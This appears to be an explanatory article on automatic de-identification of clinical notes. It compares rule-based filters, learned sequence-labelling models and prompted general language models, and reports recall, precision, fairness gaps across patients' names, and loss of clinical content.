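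Lookup also needs good registration data. In London, every patient had a first and last name on file, and 99.7% had a valid date of birth. Norgeot and colleagues considered using lookup in Philter but left it out. UCSF's lists of patient names included the names of drugs, and even after cleaning, the lists matched only 80% of the names in the notes, partly because many of those names belonged to relatives.

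The London trust knew that CRIS would miss some identifiers, so it also restricted access. A committee chaired by a mental health service user reviews each application. Approved researchers can use the data only inside the trust's firewall, and staff audit their searches every week.

### Moving the rules somewhere else

In *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents*, Ferrández, South and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when a hospital installs a filter without adapting it. They ran three rule-based tools on 225 documents from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US veterans. The documents came from the 100 most common types of VHA note and contained 5,416 identifiers.

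The researchers had asked whether any tool could reach 90% recall and 80% precision. None did, even when any overlap with an identifier counted as a catch:

| Rule-based tool | Recall, any overlap | Recall, whole identifier covered | Precision, any overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeDS | 78% | 32% | 45% |
| HMS Scrubber | 65% | 34% | 32% |
| deid | 64% | 36% | 81% |

Two machine-learning tools trained on the 2006 i2b2 records found even less, with recall of 46% and 49%, though their precision was 95% and 89%. Training them on VHA notes instead raised recall to 70% and 76%.

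The rule-based tools did much better on some identifiers than on others. For example, deid found all 16 Social Security numbers and at least part of 98% of patients' names, though it covered the whole name only 69% of the time. It found at least part of 80% of phone numbers, but the whole number only 48% of the time. Phone numbers are supposed to have a fixed format, but VHA staff also wrote extensions such as "x8900", and some numbers included country codes.

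The worst result was for names of health care units, of which deid found 12%. All the tools missed local abbreviations such as "MH" for mental health and "ECF" for extended care facility. The low result was partly a matter of definition, because the VHA researchers also counted general terms such as "ICU" and "the hospital", which many people would not consider identifying. Without this category, deid's recall would have been about 80%. Some partial catches may also have been harmless. The VHA gold standard treated "Jan 09, 2000@07:54:32" as a single date, so a tool that removed the date but left the time would not get full credit.

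The tools also removed clinical information. They misclassified "rating: 1/10" as a date, as with Carol's tremor score, and sometimes classified "BROWN" and "WALKER" as surnames.

Adapting the rules to new kinds of records helps. Tu, Klein-Geltink and colleagues (2010), in *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada*, adapted deid from hospital notes to family doctors' records. They first turned off date removal because they needed the dates for research. Deid then had a recall of 83.4% and a precision of 71.0% on their first 500 records. Recall rose to 91.5% after they replaced the American lists of cities, businesses and medical facilities with Ontario ones and added the formats of Canadian postal codes and health card numbers.

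Longer lists did not always help. When the researchers added names from a register of Ontario residents, which held more than 700,000 different last names, recall fell to 90.9%. They also added 600 eponyms to the 25 or so that deid already protected, which changed none of the scores. Eponyms were probably too rare in the sample to affect an average, but protecting one can keep a diagnosis from being removed.

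Precision improved only after the researchers listed words and phrases that the software must never remove, including drugs, body parts and common clinical terms. It rose from 72.7% to 91.3%, while recall fell from 92.6% to 88.3%. They also enlarged the sample from 750 to 1,000 records at the same time, so the list may not explain the whole change. Other errors needed their own fixes. The software had treated "fitness to drive" as part of a street address and "G2P1A1", which summarises a patient's pregnancies, as a postal code.

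The adapted version's recall still varied within Ontario. It was 86.7% on 700 records from seven other practices and 80.2% on 500 records from a group practice in another city.

Adapting a filter to another language was even harder. DSV's *Journal article accepted to the International Journal of Medical Informatics special issue* (2009) summarises an attempt by Stockholm researchers to convert an American program to Swedish. Tu and colleagues identify the program as deid. The results were poor, and the researchers concluded that Swedish needed completely new software. They also found that human annotators often disagreed about what to mark, with an average F1 of 65% between them, so unclear definitions may have been part of the problem.

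A French team also tried to convert deid to French, but the work was slow and the results were disappointing. With about the same effort, the team wrote a new system that used the same methods with French rules. It reached 83% recall and 92% precision, although the test had only 23 documents. The general approach seems to transfer to other languages better than the rules, which depend on local titles, date formats and word order.

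### What rules cost to run and maintain

Rules have practical advantages that recall doesn't measure. The same version of a filter always gives the same output for the same text, and a programmer can trace each deletion to a specific pattern or list. If the filter keeps deleting "MAE", someone can find and change the rule responsible without marking up thousands of notes and retraining a model. Tu and colleagues chose rules partly because they regularly added new clinics and wanted to add local terms as they went.

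Rule-based filters also need little computing power. In 2008, deid processed about 10 megabytes of text an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, while Neamatullah and colleagues estimated that a large US hospital produced about 22 megabytes a day. Philter processed 10,000 notes in under seven minutes on a 32-core machine. However, large lists can slow filters down. The Ontario version of deid took about 47 hours to process five years of records for 2,900 patients.

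Misspellings are difficult to fix with more rules. Neamatullah and colleagues added a spell-checker to deid, but it barely improved recall and caused many more false alarms. MeDS looks for words that closely resemble the patient's known names, which could catch "Jie" when the patient's name is Joe, but looser matching also flags ordinary words more often. Similarly, a rule that removes every word after a title such as "Mr." will catch more misspelled names but also delete more text that isn't a name.

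Upkeep is the larger burden. The CRIS team spent about three years running small tests and adding formats that the software had missed, and it kept checking for new ones because staff change how they write. A new clinic or a renamed ward can require another update. *Pseudonymization tools for medical research*, a 2025 review, lists a 2024 update to CRATE's code, seven years after the tool's release, and researchers were still comparing deid and Philter with newer tools in 2026. But an update to the shared code can't supply a hospital's own abbreviations and ward names, so someone at each hospital has to keep those current.

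## How do learned filters work, and what happens at a new hospital?

Instead of written rules, a learned filter relies on examples, usually hundreds or thousands of notes in which people have marked the identifiers.

Most learned filters treat de-identification as sequence labelling. The software splits the text into tokens and gives each token one label, as in this sentence about Carol Huntington:

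| Dr. | Osei | told | Carol | Huntington | it | is | not | Huntington | 's | disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-DOCTOR | O | B-PATIENT | I-PATIENT | O | O | O | O | O | O |

B marks the beginning of an identifier, I marks a token inside one, and O marks every other token. A decoder then joins each B to any I labels of the same type that follow it, which gives two spans here, "Osei" and "Carol Huntington". The second "Huntington" gets an O because of the words around it. *A Comparative Evaluation of Transformer Models for De-identification of Clinical Text Data* (Meaney, Kalia and colleagues, 2022) uses 20 types of identifier and therefore 41 labels, a B and an I for each type plus the O.

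The model scores every label for every token, but picking the highest score each time can produce nonsense. Suppose "Carol" scores 1.0 for O and 0.9 for B-PATIENT, while "Huntington" scores 0.5 for O and 1.2 for I-PATIENT. The highest scores are O and then I-PATIENT, an identifier with no beginning. Many filters therefore choose the sequence with the highest total:

total score = sum over all tokens of (score of the label for that token + score for following the previous label)

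If putting I-PATIENT after O subtracts 5 points and the other steps subtract nothing, the nonsensical sequence totals −2.8. The sequence B-PATIENT, I-PATIENT has the highest total, 2.1, so the filter removes the full name.

A hospital can also make the filter more cautious by lowering the score for O. Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020) adjusted a filter this way in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*. On the records from the 2014 i2b2 contest, recall rose from 97.1% to 99.1%, but precision fell from 98.3% to 85.7%.

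### From hand-picked clues to pretrained models

A conditional random field (CRF) is the method that scores whole sequences. In early filters, people had to choose the clues the CRF could use. *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) lists typical ones, including capitalisation, part of speech and whether a word appears in a dictionary. Training then set how much each clue counted, so nobody had to write a separate rule for a capitalised word after "son".

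The best systems in the 2006 contest scored above 98% on F1. In 2014, the top two teams both combined a CRF with some rules. Yang and colleagues put the best 2014 score at around 95%, while Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, put it at 97.7%. The difference probably comes from how matches or categories were counted. The 790 training records also gave systems very few examples of some identifiers to learn from. According to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*, they held 7,502 dates but only four email addresses and two web addresses.

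In 2017, Dernoncourt and colleagues replaced the hand-picked clues with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward as it goes. Festag and Spreckelsen (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning for the Detection of Protected Health Information*, describe a version of it that works in four steps:

1. It turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, and words with similar uses get similar numbers.
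2. A small network processes the word's letters forwards and backwards to produce a second list. This helps with surnames and misspellings that never appeared in training.
3. A second network processes the whole passage in both directions, so the result for each word reflects the words before and after it.
4. A final layer turns that result into a probability for each label.

The filter could now use the whole passage without anyone specifying which words mattered. Hartman and colleagues report that the original network had 97.4% recall and 98.3% precision on the 2014 contest records.

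Transformers came next, in work such as that of Johnson, Bulgarelli and Pollard in 2020. A transformer compares every token in a passage directly with every other token. It computes three vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The new representation of token i is the weighted average of all the value vectors. The filter can therefore draw directly on "her son Peter" when it processes the "Peter" in "Phone Peter on 555-0142" several sentences later, whereas a recurrent network has to carry that information through every word in between.

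Transformers also use knowledge from outside the marked-up notes. Before training on de-identification, they learn to fill in missing words in large amounts of ordinary text. RoBERTa, the best model that Meaney and colleagues tested, had learned from 160 gigabytes of such text. After further training on the 2014 contest records, it had 96.7% recall and 96.7% precision. Its accuracy was above 99%, but only 3.6% of the tokens were identifiers, so a filter that removed nothing would have been about 96% accurate.

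RoBERTa's scores were no higher than those of the 2017 recurrent network. The two tests differed because Meaney and colleagues could use only 1,223 of the 1,304 records, but the contest records were probably no longer much use for telling which design was better.

### The same filter on another hospital's notes

A high score on the contest records shows that a filter works on notes from the hospital group that supplied its training examples. Yang and colleagues tested a filter elsewhere by training a recurrent network with a CRF on the 2014 contest records and running it on 39 types of notes from University of Florida Health. F1 for exact matches fell from 95.5% to 85.7%. With looser matching, the share of identifiers the filter missed rose from 5.0% to 13.5%.

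Moore and colleagues found a much larger drop. They ran six tools on six sets of notes, including the nursing notes from Neamatullah and colleagues' work on deid. The table shows what share of name tokens four of the tools found:

| Tool | 2014 contest records | Nursing notes | Toronto radiology reports | Hamilton radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the 2014 records | 72% | 39% | 14% | 63% |
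| PyDeID (rules and dictionaries) | 94% | 97% | 57% | 93% |
| deid (rules and dictionaries) | 81% | 97% | 50% | 68% |
| Philter (rules and dictionaries) | 90% | 68% | 56% | 74% |

The nursing-note comparison gives two of the dictionary tools, PyDeID and deid, an advantage because both were built on notes from the hospital that the nursing notes came from. Philter, which was not built on that hospital's notes, found only 68% of the names. PyDeID also raised many false alarms. Its F1 for all types of identifier in the nursing notes was 31%, compared with 63% for RoBERTa.

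This RoBERTa model also seems to have been weak at finding names, since it found only 72% of them even in the 2014 contest's test records, which came from the same collection as its training records. A recurrent network that Hartman and colleagues trained on the same contest records found 92.9% of the names in the nursing notes, with a precision of 73.1%. Both teams used the same improved set of human labels. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of what learned filters in general would find, but it shows how badly one can fail after training on a standard dataset.

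Newer filters still lose accuracy on some kinds of identifier at a new hospital. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on about 13,000 Stanford notes. It found 79% of hospital names in other Stanford notes but only 39% in the 2014 contest records. The share it found fell much less for doctors' names, from 90% to 85%, and for patients' names, from 88% to 79%. On a separate set of radiology reports, it found 94% of dates, 96% of ID numbers and 99% of phone numbers. These have similar formats in many hospitals, whereas hospital names are mostly local.

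Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*. They trained BERT, a fairly small transformer, on 1,000 discharge summaries from the US database MIMIC-III. Its recall was 99% on other summaries from the database and 98% on referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta. When they trained it on only about 160 of the letters instead, its recall on the MIMIC-III summaries was also 98%.

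However, the real identifiers had been removed from both sets before the test, and the researchers replaced them with invented ones from the same generator, using its US settings. The test therefore gave BERT a new kind of document with familiar kinds of names and addresses, whereas at a real new hospital both the documents and the identifiers would change.

Larger models did not necessarily transfer better. After training on the letters, Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had 90% recall on them but only 64% on the discharge summaries. It processed about 440 words a second on a graphics processor, compared with about 2,050 for BERT. Two prompted language models with 70 billion or more parameters processed only 8 to 10 words a second. For a hospital with millions of notes, BERT's speed could matter more than a small difference in recall.

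### What changes between hospitals

Note templates differ, and a filter can come to depend on them. Moore and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa did badly on the nursing notes partly because most names in the 2014 records are near the top of the document, close to details such as the record number. Nurses put names in less predictable places.

Hartman and colleagues saw this dependence when they trained a filter on discharge summaries and ran it on radiology reports. It missed 597 identifiers, 577 of which were the seven-digit record number at the top of every report. Adding one simple rule for that number raised recall from 65.7% to 99.4%.

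Local names and abbreviations are harder to fix with a single rule. Hartman and colleagues tested a filter trained on the 2014 records against the nursing notes, and it missed 441 identifiers. Of these, 272 were locations, mainly terms such as "MICU" (a medical intensive care unit) and "cath lab", which never appeared in the 2014 records. Recall was 76.6% with locations counted and 89.1% without them.

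Some apparent failures occur because datasets define identifiers differently. The Stanford filter found 78% of ages in Stanford notes but almost none in the 2014 contest records, which Posada and colleagues attribute to different definitions of the age label. Datasets also differ on whether years on their own, professions and organisations count as identifiers. Yang and colleagues made the definitions consistent before testing their filter in Florida, so the ten-point fall in F1 there must have had other causes.

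The invented names in the training data can also cause trouble. A filter can't learn much about real names from the shuffled syllables in the 2006 contest records, for example. Hartman and colleagues trained the same network on three different datasets and measured how many names each version found:

| Training data | Names found in nursing notes | Names found in heart ultrasound reports |
|---|---|---|
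| 2006 contest records | 69.0% | 54.2% |
| 2014 contest records | 92.9% | 95.5% |
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 94.3% | 99.6% |

All three datasets contained surrogates, but those in the 2006 records were less realistic than those in the 2014 records and the discharge summaries. This may partly explain why the learned tools that Ferrández and colleagues trained on the 2006 records found less than half of the identifiers in veterans' notes.

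### Whose names the filters miss

A filter trained on realistic names can still protect some patients better than others. Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *In the Name of Fairness* by putting different names into the same notes. They made 16 sets of names, each with 20 first names and 20 last names. The sets differed by gender, associated race or ethnicity, popularity, and the decade in which the first names were popular. They then filled the gaps in 100 real discharge summaries ten times with names from each set, which produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

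They ran nine tools on these notes, including services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Recall ranged from 63% to 97%, and most tools had statistically significant gaps by race and name popularity. NeuroNER, a recurrent network trained on the 2014 contest records, found 94% of names overall. But its recall for names associated with Asian people was about nine percentage points below its average for the four racial and ethnic groups. All three commercial services did better on names associated with White and Hispanic people than on those associated with Black and Asian people. Gender made much less difference.

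The rarity of a name explains only part of the racial gap. On average, the tools found the rarest White names more often than Asian names that were more common in the US. Philter, the rule-based tool, had almost no gap, but it found only 79% of the names.

Names that are also ordinary words or places were especially hard to find. The tools missed An Dizon and An Son most often, and Cleveland Spikes fifth most often. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran another test using only ambiguous first names, such as Faith and June for White patients, Prince and Ivory for Black patients, and Long and Young for Asian patients. For most tools, the groups still ranked in roughly the same order, so ambiguity explains many of the misses but not necessarily the gap between groups.

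The groups are approximate. Xiao and colleagues matched first names to race using US mortgage applications, which leave out people who could not afford to apply, and 20 first names can't represent everyone in a group. But they used the same notes with every set of names, so differences in how doctors write about different patients are unlikely to explain the gaps.

The researchers then tried to reduce the gaps by training two of the tools further. They used either the 2014 contest records or Wikipedia articles, and filled them with either 160 varied names or 160 popular ones. They tested the tools on names that had not appeared in this training:

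| Further training | spaCy recall | NeuroNER recall | NeuroNER average gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 95.3% | 4.4 points |
| Clinical notes, varied names | 95.0% | 97.8% | 1.9 points |
| Clinical notes, popular names | 73.7% | 86.5% | 6.5 points |
| Wikipedia, varied names | 83.0% | 94.3% | 4.1 points |
| Wikipedia, popular names | 49.2% | 77.7% | 6.2 points |

The last column shows the average gap between each group's recall and the overall recall. Training on clinical notes with varied names gave the best results for both tools. Training on popular names made NeuroNER worse than no further training, even when the names were in clinical notes. A hospital that fills its training notes with names from a short list of common ones could therefore make its filter less safe, particularly for patients whose names are unlike those on the list.

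Zambare and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 but changed the addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers as well as the names, keeping the notes in English. After training on US identifiers, BERT found 83% of identifiers generated with French settings, 80% with Mandarin or Hindi, 77% with Spanish and 75% with Bengali. Results for masculine and feminine names generally differed by less than five points.

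They then trained BERT on identifiers from all five languages and several varieties of English, which raised recall above 99% for every language. When they left out the language they were testing, recall was still at least 98%. Variety seems to help even with kinds of names and addresses that were not in the filter's training data. These figures may overstate recall for real patients, because the generator has only a small pool of identifiers for some languages.

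### How much local labelling helps

A hospital can recover much of the lost accuracy by marking up some of its own notes. Yang and colleagues trained their filter on 233 Florida notes containing 3,506 identifiers, and also gave it lists of names and places. They compared this with training on about 20,600 identifiers from the 2014 contest records:

| Training data, all with the added lists | F1 in Florida, exact matches |
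|---|---|
| Contest records only | 87.4% |
| Florida notes only | 92.0% |
| Contest records, then Florida notes | 92.9% |

The Florida notes were more useful than the contest records even though they had only about a sixth as many identifiers. But the best version still missed many local details. With looser matching, it found 63% of institutions and 47% of cities, compared with 95% of people's names. It also missed all four web addresses in the test, and its training data had only six.

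Hartman and colleagues measured how many local examples a filter needs. A filter trained on the 2014 contest records needed about 20 marked names to improve its recall on radiology reports, about 80 for discharge summaries and about 100 for nursing notes. Radiology reports probably needed the fewest because they have a fairly uniform structure. For discharge summaries, about 1,000 marked names brought recall close to the 97.1% of a fully customised filter, and further labelling added little.

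One person could mark up 233 notes in about six hours, based on an earlier finding, cited by Zambare and colleagues, that a person takes about 87 seconds on average to de-identify a note. Long notes and double-checking would add to this. The hospital also needs separate marked-up notes to test whether the training worked. Yang and colleagues set aside 200 for this.

Notes in which nobody has labelled the identifiers can also improve a filter. Hartman and colleagues used about two million of them to teach their filter which words are used similarly in hospital writing, and its recall on the nursing notes rose from 76.2% to 81.8%. A smaller collection of only nursing notes raised recall to just 76.9%, apparently because its vocabulary was too limited.

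Hospitals could also train a filter together, but they can't freely exchange notes full of real names. Even sharing a trained filter carries some risk, because an attacker may be able to recover personal details from it. Festag and Spreckelsen tested a method in which each site keeps its notes and shares only some of the changes that training makes to the model. Five sites training this way reached an average F1 of 95.5%, compared with 96.2% for one model trained on all the notes. The researchers created the five sites by dividing up the 2014 contest records, so the test did not show whether the method would work for hospitals with different templates, abbreviations and patients.

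## How well do general language models redact when asked?

A hospital that trains its own filter has to mark up notes first. A general-purpose language model can instead work from a prompt, which is a set of written instructions that may include a few examples. If the model misses ward names, someone can add a sentence about them to the prompt and run the model again.

### Rewriting the note or listing what to remove

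A hospital can ask the model to rewrite the note. Given "Phone Peter on 555-0142 with the result", the model returns "Phone [NAME] on [PHONE] with the result". It generates this text one token at a time, including the words that should stay the same. It usually copies those words correctly, but it might turn a blood pressure of 128/79 into 128/70, or write "confirms Huntington's disease" where the doctor wrote "rules out". Researchers call such invented output hallucination.

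The hospital can instead ask the model for a list of what to remove, such as "Peter" (name) and "555-0142" (phone). Ordinary software then finds each item in the original note and replaces it. The rest of the note stays exactly as the doctor wrote it, because the model doesn't rewrite it. If the model lists a name that isn't in the note, such as "Dr. Patel", the software finds nothing to replace.

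A faulty list of identifiers can't reword a sentence or add a symptom, but it can still cause leaks and over-redaction. The model may miss a name, or it may list "Huntington", and the software will then also delete the word from "Huntington's disease". If the model lists "14 March, 2023" and the note has no comma, software that needs an exact match will leave the date in place. Posada and colleagues, who used lists for their Stanford notes, told their models to copy each item exactly, including the spaces, and to list every occurrence separately.

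*RedacBench* (2026), a benchmark for redaction with language models, gives a rough estimate of how often rewriting adds information. When GPT-4.1 redacted texts by rewriting them, 150 of the 4,460 statements in the rewritten texts (3.4%) had no support in the originals. This count includes deliberate substitutions, such as "Alice" for "Patti", so the share of real distortions is probably lower.

Software can catch many such changes by comparing the rewritten note with the original and rejecting any difference outside the placeholders. This matters because several of the main tests of general models, including the next one, had the model rewrite the note.

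### General models against purpose-built tools

Kuo and colleagues ran five general models and four purpose-built tools on 3,650 radiology and histopathology (tissue examination) records from Oxford University Hospitals. They told the general models to replace each identifier with its type and to add no other text. They also tried giving the models one, five or ten examples. The table shows results for some of the tools, with ten examples for each general model:

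| Tool | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure de-identification service | Purpose-built | 95.0% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AnonCAT, adapted to the hospital | Purpose-built | 85.0% | 97.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 | General | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | General | 80.7% | 85.6% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | General | 90.4% | 29.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemma-7b | General | 90.5% | 2.1% | 4.1% |

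A single clinician had an F1 score of 97.7% on a fairly lenient test. The best purpose-built tool came closest to that score, and GPT-4 scored slightly lower. Gemma's precision was below 3.65%, which is what a filter that deletes everything would score on these records.

Gemma did so badly because it mostly wrote new text. It added medical history ("historical factors include prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back"), made up a follow-up appointment and translated some passages into other languages. The records averaged about 130 words, and turning one of Gemma's outputs back into the original took an average of about 740 single-character edits, compared with 53 for GPT-4. Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B sometimes explained what they had done or produced long strings of punctuation, but Kuo and colleagues saw neither problem once the models had ten examples.

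They found no hallucinations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or any of the purpose-built tools, but they read only 50 outputs for each combination of model and number of examples. If 6% of a model's outputs contained invented text, a random sample of 50 would include none of those outputs about one time in 20. For a hospital with a million records, even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 records with false information.

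The results also varied by type of record. GPT-4's F1 was 94.9% on general histopathology reports, which follow a template, but 67.2% on X-ray records for bones and joints, which are free text and contain many fractures named after people. The test shows little about patients' names, because only 31 of the 6,901 names belonged to patients or relatives and the rest belonged to staff.

Kuo and colleagues ran these models between April and June 2024, and newer general models have done better against purpose-built tools.

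### A test with newer models

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models on 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. Three annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, of which about 72% were dates and 22% were names.

The researchers ran the models in May and June 2026, using a prompt that listed the 18 Safe Harbor categories with examples. They compared them with TiDE, a Stanford system that combines a learned model, patterns and a lookup of each patient's known details, and with OpenMed PII, a transformer trained to find personal information:

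| Filter | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| TiDE, without its patient list | 75.9% | 77.9% |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 74.3% |

Sonnet's F1 averaged 0.918 over five runs, compared with 0.779 for TiDE. The gap was widest for identifiers in unusual formats. TiDE found 48% of phone numbers, while the four best general models averaged about 97%. TiDE probably missed so many because many were pager codes and internal extensions.

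This comparison put TiDE at a disadvantage, because Palacios and colleagues turned off its lookup of patients' details to match the general models, which had no such list. They also tested the systems on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which contained mostly standard identifiers. On these notes, TiDE had the highest recall of any system (97.6% without the patient list and 97.1% with it), although Opus still had a slightly higher F1 (89.4% against 86.6%). The large advantage over TiDE on the cancer notes therefore seems to depend on the kinds of identifiers in them, and a hospital whose notes contain mostly ordinary names and dates may gain little from a general model.

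Performance also varied among general models. DeepSeek V3.2 had a recall of 98.3%, higher than Sonnet's, but it raised 2,264 false alarms compared with Sonnet's 679. GPT-oss-20B cut some notes short, which put its recall below TiDE's.

Even models with high recall left at least one identifier in many notes. DeepSeek and GLM-5 removed every identifier from about 60% of the notes, and no model did so for more than 65%. The notes averaged 53 identifiers each. If every note had contained that many and DeepSeek's misses had been independent, its recall would have left only about 40% of the notes clean. Its misses were apparently concentrated in some of the notes, as in earlier tests of other filters.

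### Naming the hospital's own identifiers

Sonnet missed 211 identifiers in one run, and 61 of them were local. These were 38 abbreviations, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and eight department or clinic codes. A model given only the 18 legal categories has little basis for distinguishing "TCH" from a medical abbreviation.

Palacios and colleagues then added four categories to the prompt: staff names next to credentials, pager and internal phone numbers, institution names and abbreviations, and building names. Sonnet's local misses fell from 61 to 13. But it also began to remove harmless details, so the researchers wrote a third version with examples of what to keep, such as clock times, laboratory values, drug doses and ages under 90. These are Sonnet's average results over five runs:

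| Prompt | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Legal categories only | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| Local categories added | 97.5% | 80.7% |
| Local categories and examples of what to keep | 96.9% | 82.9% |

The original prompt had the best F1 by these scores, but results differed for other models. The examples of what to keep helped most with models that had been deleting too much, such as GPT-oss-120B, whose precision rose from 19.8% with the first prompt to 92.4% with the third. Adding the local categories lowered MiniMax M2.5's recall by 14 percentage points. Hospitals therefore need to retest a prompt before using it with a different model.

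The researchers also tried several arrangements in which a model checked its own or another model's work, but none had a higher F1 score than a single pass with the third prompt.

### The 414 extra redactions

Some of the apparent false alarms were real identifiers. The models removed 414 items that were missing from the gold standard but looked like local identifiers, including hospital abbreviations, building names and operating room codes. Palacios and colleagues picked the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most, and a specialist who reviewed 49 of the removed items in context judged them all to be protected health information.

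The 49 items covered 22 different terms. The researchers marked these terms wherever they appeared in the ten notes, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the new marks, the prompt with only the legal categories had recall of 84.7% on these notes, down from 97.2% with the old ones. The third prompt reached 98.1% because it caught nearly all of the added terms.

This is good evidence that the annotators had missed local identifiers, but it doesn't show that all 414 items were sensitive. The 49 came from the notes with the most disagreement, so they were not a random sample. The new marks were also based on what the models had removed, so an identifier that every model missed would still be unmarked. The researchers wrote the extra instructions after studying Sonnet's errors on the same 100 notes, and the prompt's examples include "TCH", "TXCH" and "BCM", three abbreviations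 the annotators had missed. The 98.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well the prompt would work on new notes, even at the same hospital.

Whether all of these terms need to be removed is also debatable. Someone who receives a set of notes from Texas Children's Hospital already knows where the patients were treated, so they learn nothing new from "TCH". The name of a small specialist clinic could do much more to narrow down who the patient is. Palacios and colleagues argue that such names fall under Safe Harbor's catch-all item and can help identify a patient when combined with a rare diagnosis and a date.

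### What happens to the clinical content

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues measured how often false alarms removed or changed clinical details such as diagnoses and drug names. They ran several filters on 204 referral letters to rheumatologists and on 2,000 discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III database. For three filters on each set, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 randomly chosen false alarms and counted how many changed clinically relevant information.

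Llama 3.3, a general model that the researchers told to rewrite each letter, seemed to do worst on the letters. It changed clinical information in 89 of its 500 false alarms, compared with 22 and 14 for the other two filters. But it raised far fewer false alarms in total. Multiplying each filter's rate by its total number of false alarms gives a rough estimate of the clinical details lost per document:

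| Documents | Filter | All false alarms | Clinical changes in 500 | Estimated changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 89 | 2 |
| Referral letters | Deidentify, modified | 18,485 | 22 | 4 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT and Presidio | 29,609 | 14 | 4 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 252 | 13 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 444 | 14 |
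| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 263 | 4 |

By this estimate, Llama did the least damage to the letters but about three times as much damage as ClinicalBERT to the discharge summaries. ClinicalBERT had an advantage on the summaries because its developers trained it on notes from MIMIC-III. The estimates for the letters are uncertain because they rest on as few as 14 cases.

For every filter, physicians rated at least two-thirds of the clinical changes as ones that could affect diagnosis or treatment. One such change removed "stop" from "stop smoking". The reviewers also counted corrections to drug names as clinical changes. Even if such a correction looks helpful, a researcher would no longer be reading what the doctor wrote.

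Standard scores treat all these errors alike, and they can also miss changes a model makes when it rewrites the text. Palacios and colleagues, for example, counted an identifier as caught if its text no longer appeared in the output, and counted a false alarm when a placeholder matched nothing in the gold standard. A model that dropped a whole sentence containing a name would get credit for removing the name. The researchers did reject outputs less than half as long as the original, which catches severe cases but not the loss of a single sentence.

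Automatic checks of clinical content are not yet reliable either. One earlier measure uses a model to predict diagnosis codes from the note before and after filtering, then compares the two sets. It misses changes to a patient's history or job, which usually leave the codes the same. Its correlation with the reviewers' judgements was 0.04 on the discharge summaries and −0.34 on the letters, where it tended to give better scores to letters that had lost more clinical content.

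Aghakasiri and colleagues built an alternative in which Llama compares the two versions 20 tokens at a time and decides whether the clinical meaning changed. Its results correlated with the reviewers' at 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on the discharge summaries. When it checked Llama's own work on discharge summaries, it found eight of ten real changes but also raised 64 false alarms. It could help a person choose which notes to check but not replace that person.

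Published scores can also be hard to compare, even when studies draw on the same dataset. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* lists two studies that tested GPT-4, without giving it examples, on records from the 2014 i2b2 contest. One reported an F1 of 58% and the other 99%. Differences in prompts, in the selection of records and in what researchers count as a correct detection could all contribute to the gap, and some studies don't publish their final prompts.

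### Keeping the notes inside the hospital

Many hospitals can't send patient notes to an outside company, or would need a special agreement to do so. Partly for this reason, *De-identification of Turkish Electronic Health Records Using Local Large Language Models* (Koçak, Ismayilov and Akçali) tests 11 open models that can run on a hospital's own computers.

Wiest and colleagues published a tool for this purpose in 2025, called LLM-Anonymizer. A local model finds the identifiers in a document, and the software then removes them and produces a table of what it removed. The survey in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* gives their results for 250 clinical letters, with precision read approximately from a graph:

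| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Anonymizer | 99% | about 80% |
| Llama-3 70B | 99% | about 50% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99% | about 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | about 50% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 92% | about 30% |

Presidio, which is not a general language model, found 82% of the identifying text but wrongly removed 29% of the harmless text, compared with 2% to 3% for the language models.

Llama-3 8B did far better here than in the study by Kuo and colleagues, where it also found 99% of identifiers but had a precision of about 8%. Part of the difference may be that the model was used here to find identifiers instead of rewriting the records, so its comments and made-up text would not end up in the document. But the two studies also used different documents, prompts and ways of counting, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the method helped.

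Another option is to use a large model once, to label training data for a small one. Posada and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a detailed prompt and had it label about 13,000 Stanford notes. They then trained DeBERTa v3, a 184-million-parameter transformer, on those labels. People labeled a separate set of 1,381 notes for testing. The researchers used a few of these notes to refine the prompt, but they did not train DeBERTa on any human labels.

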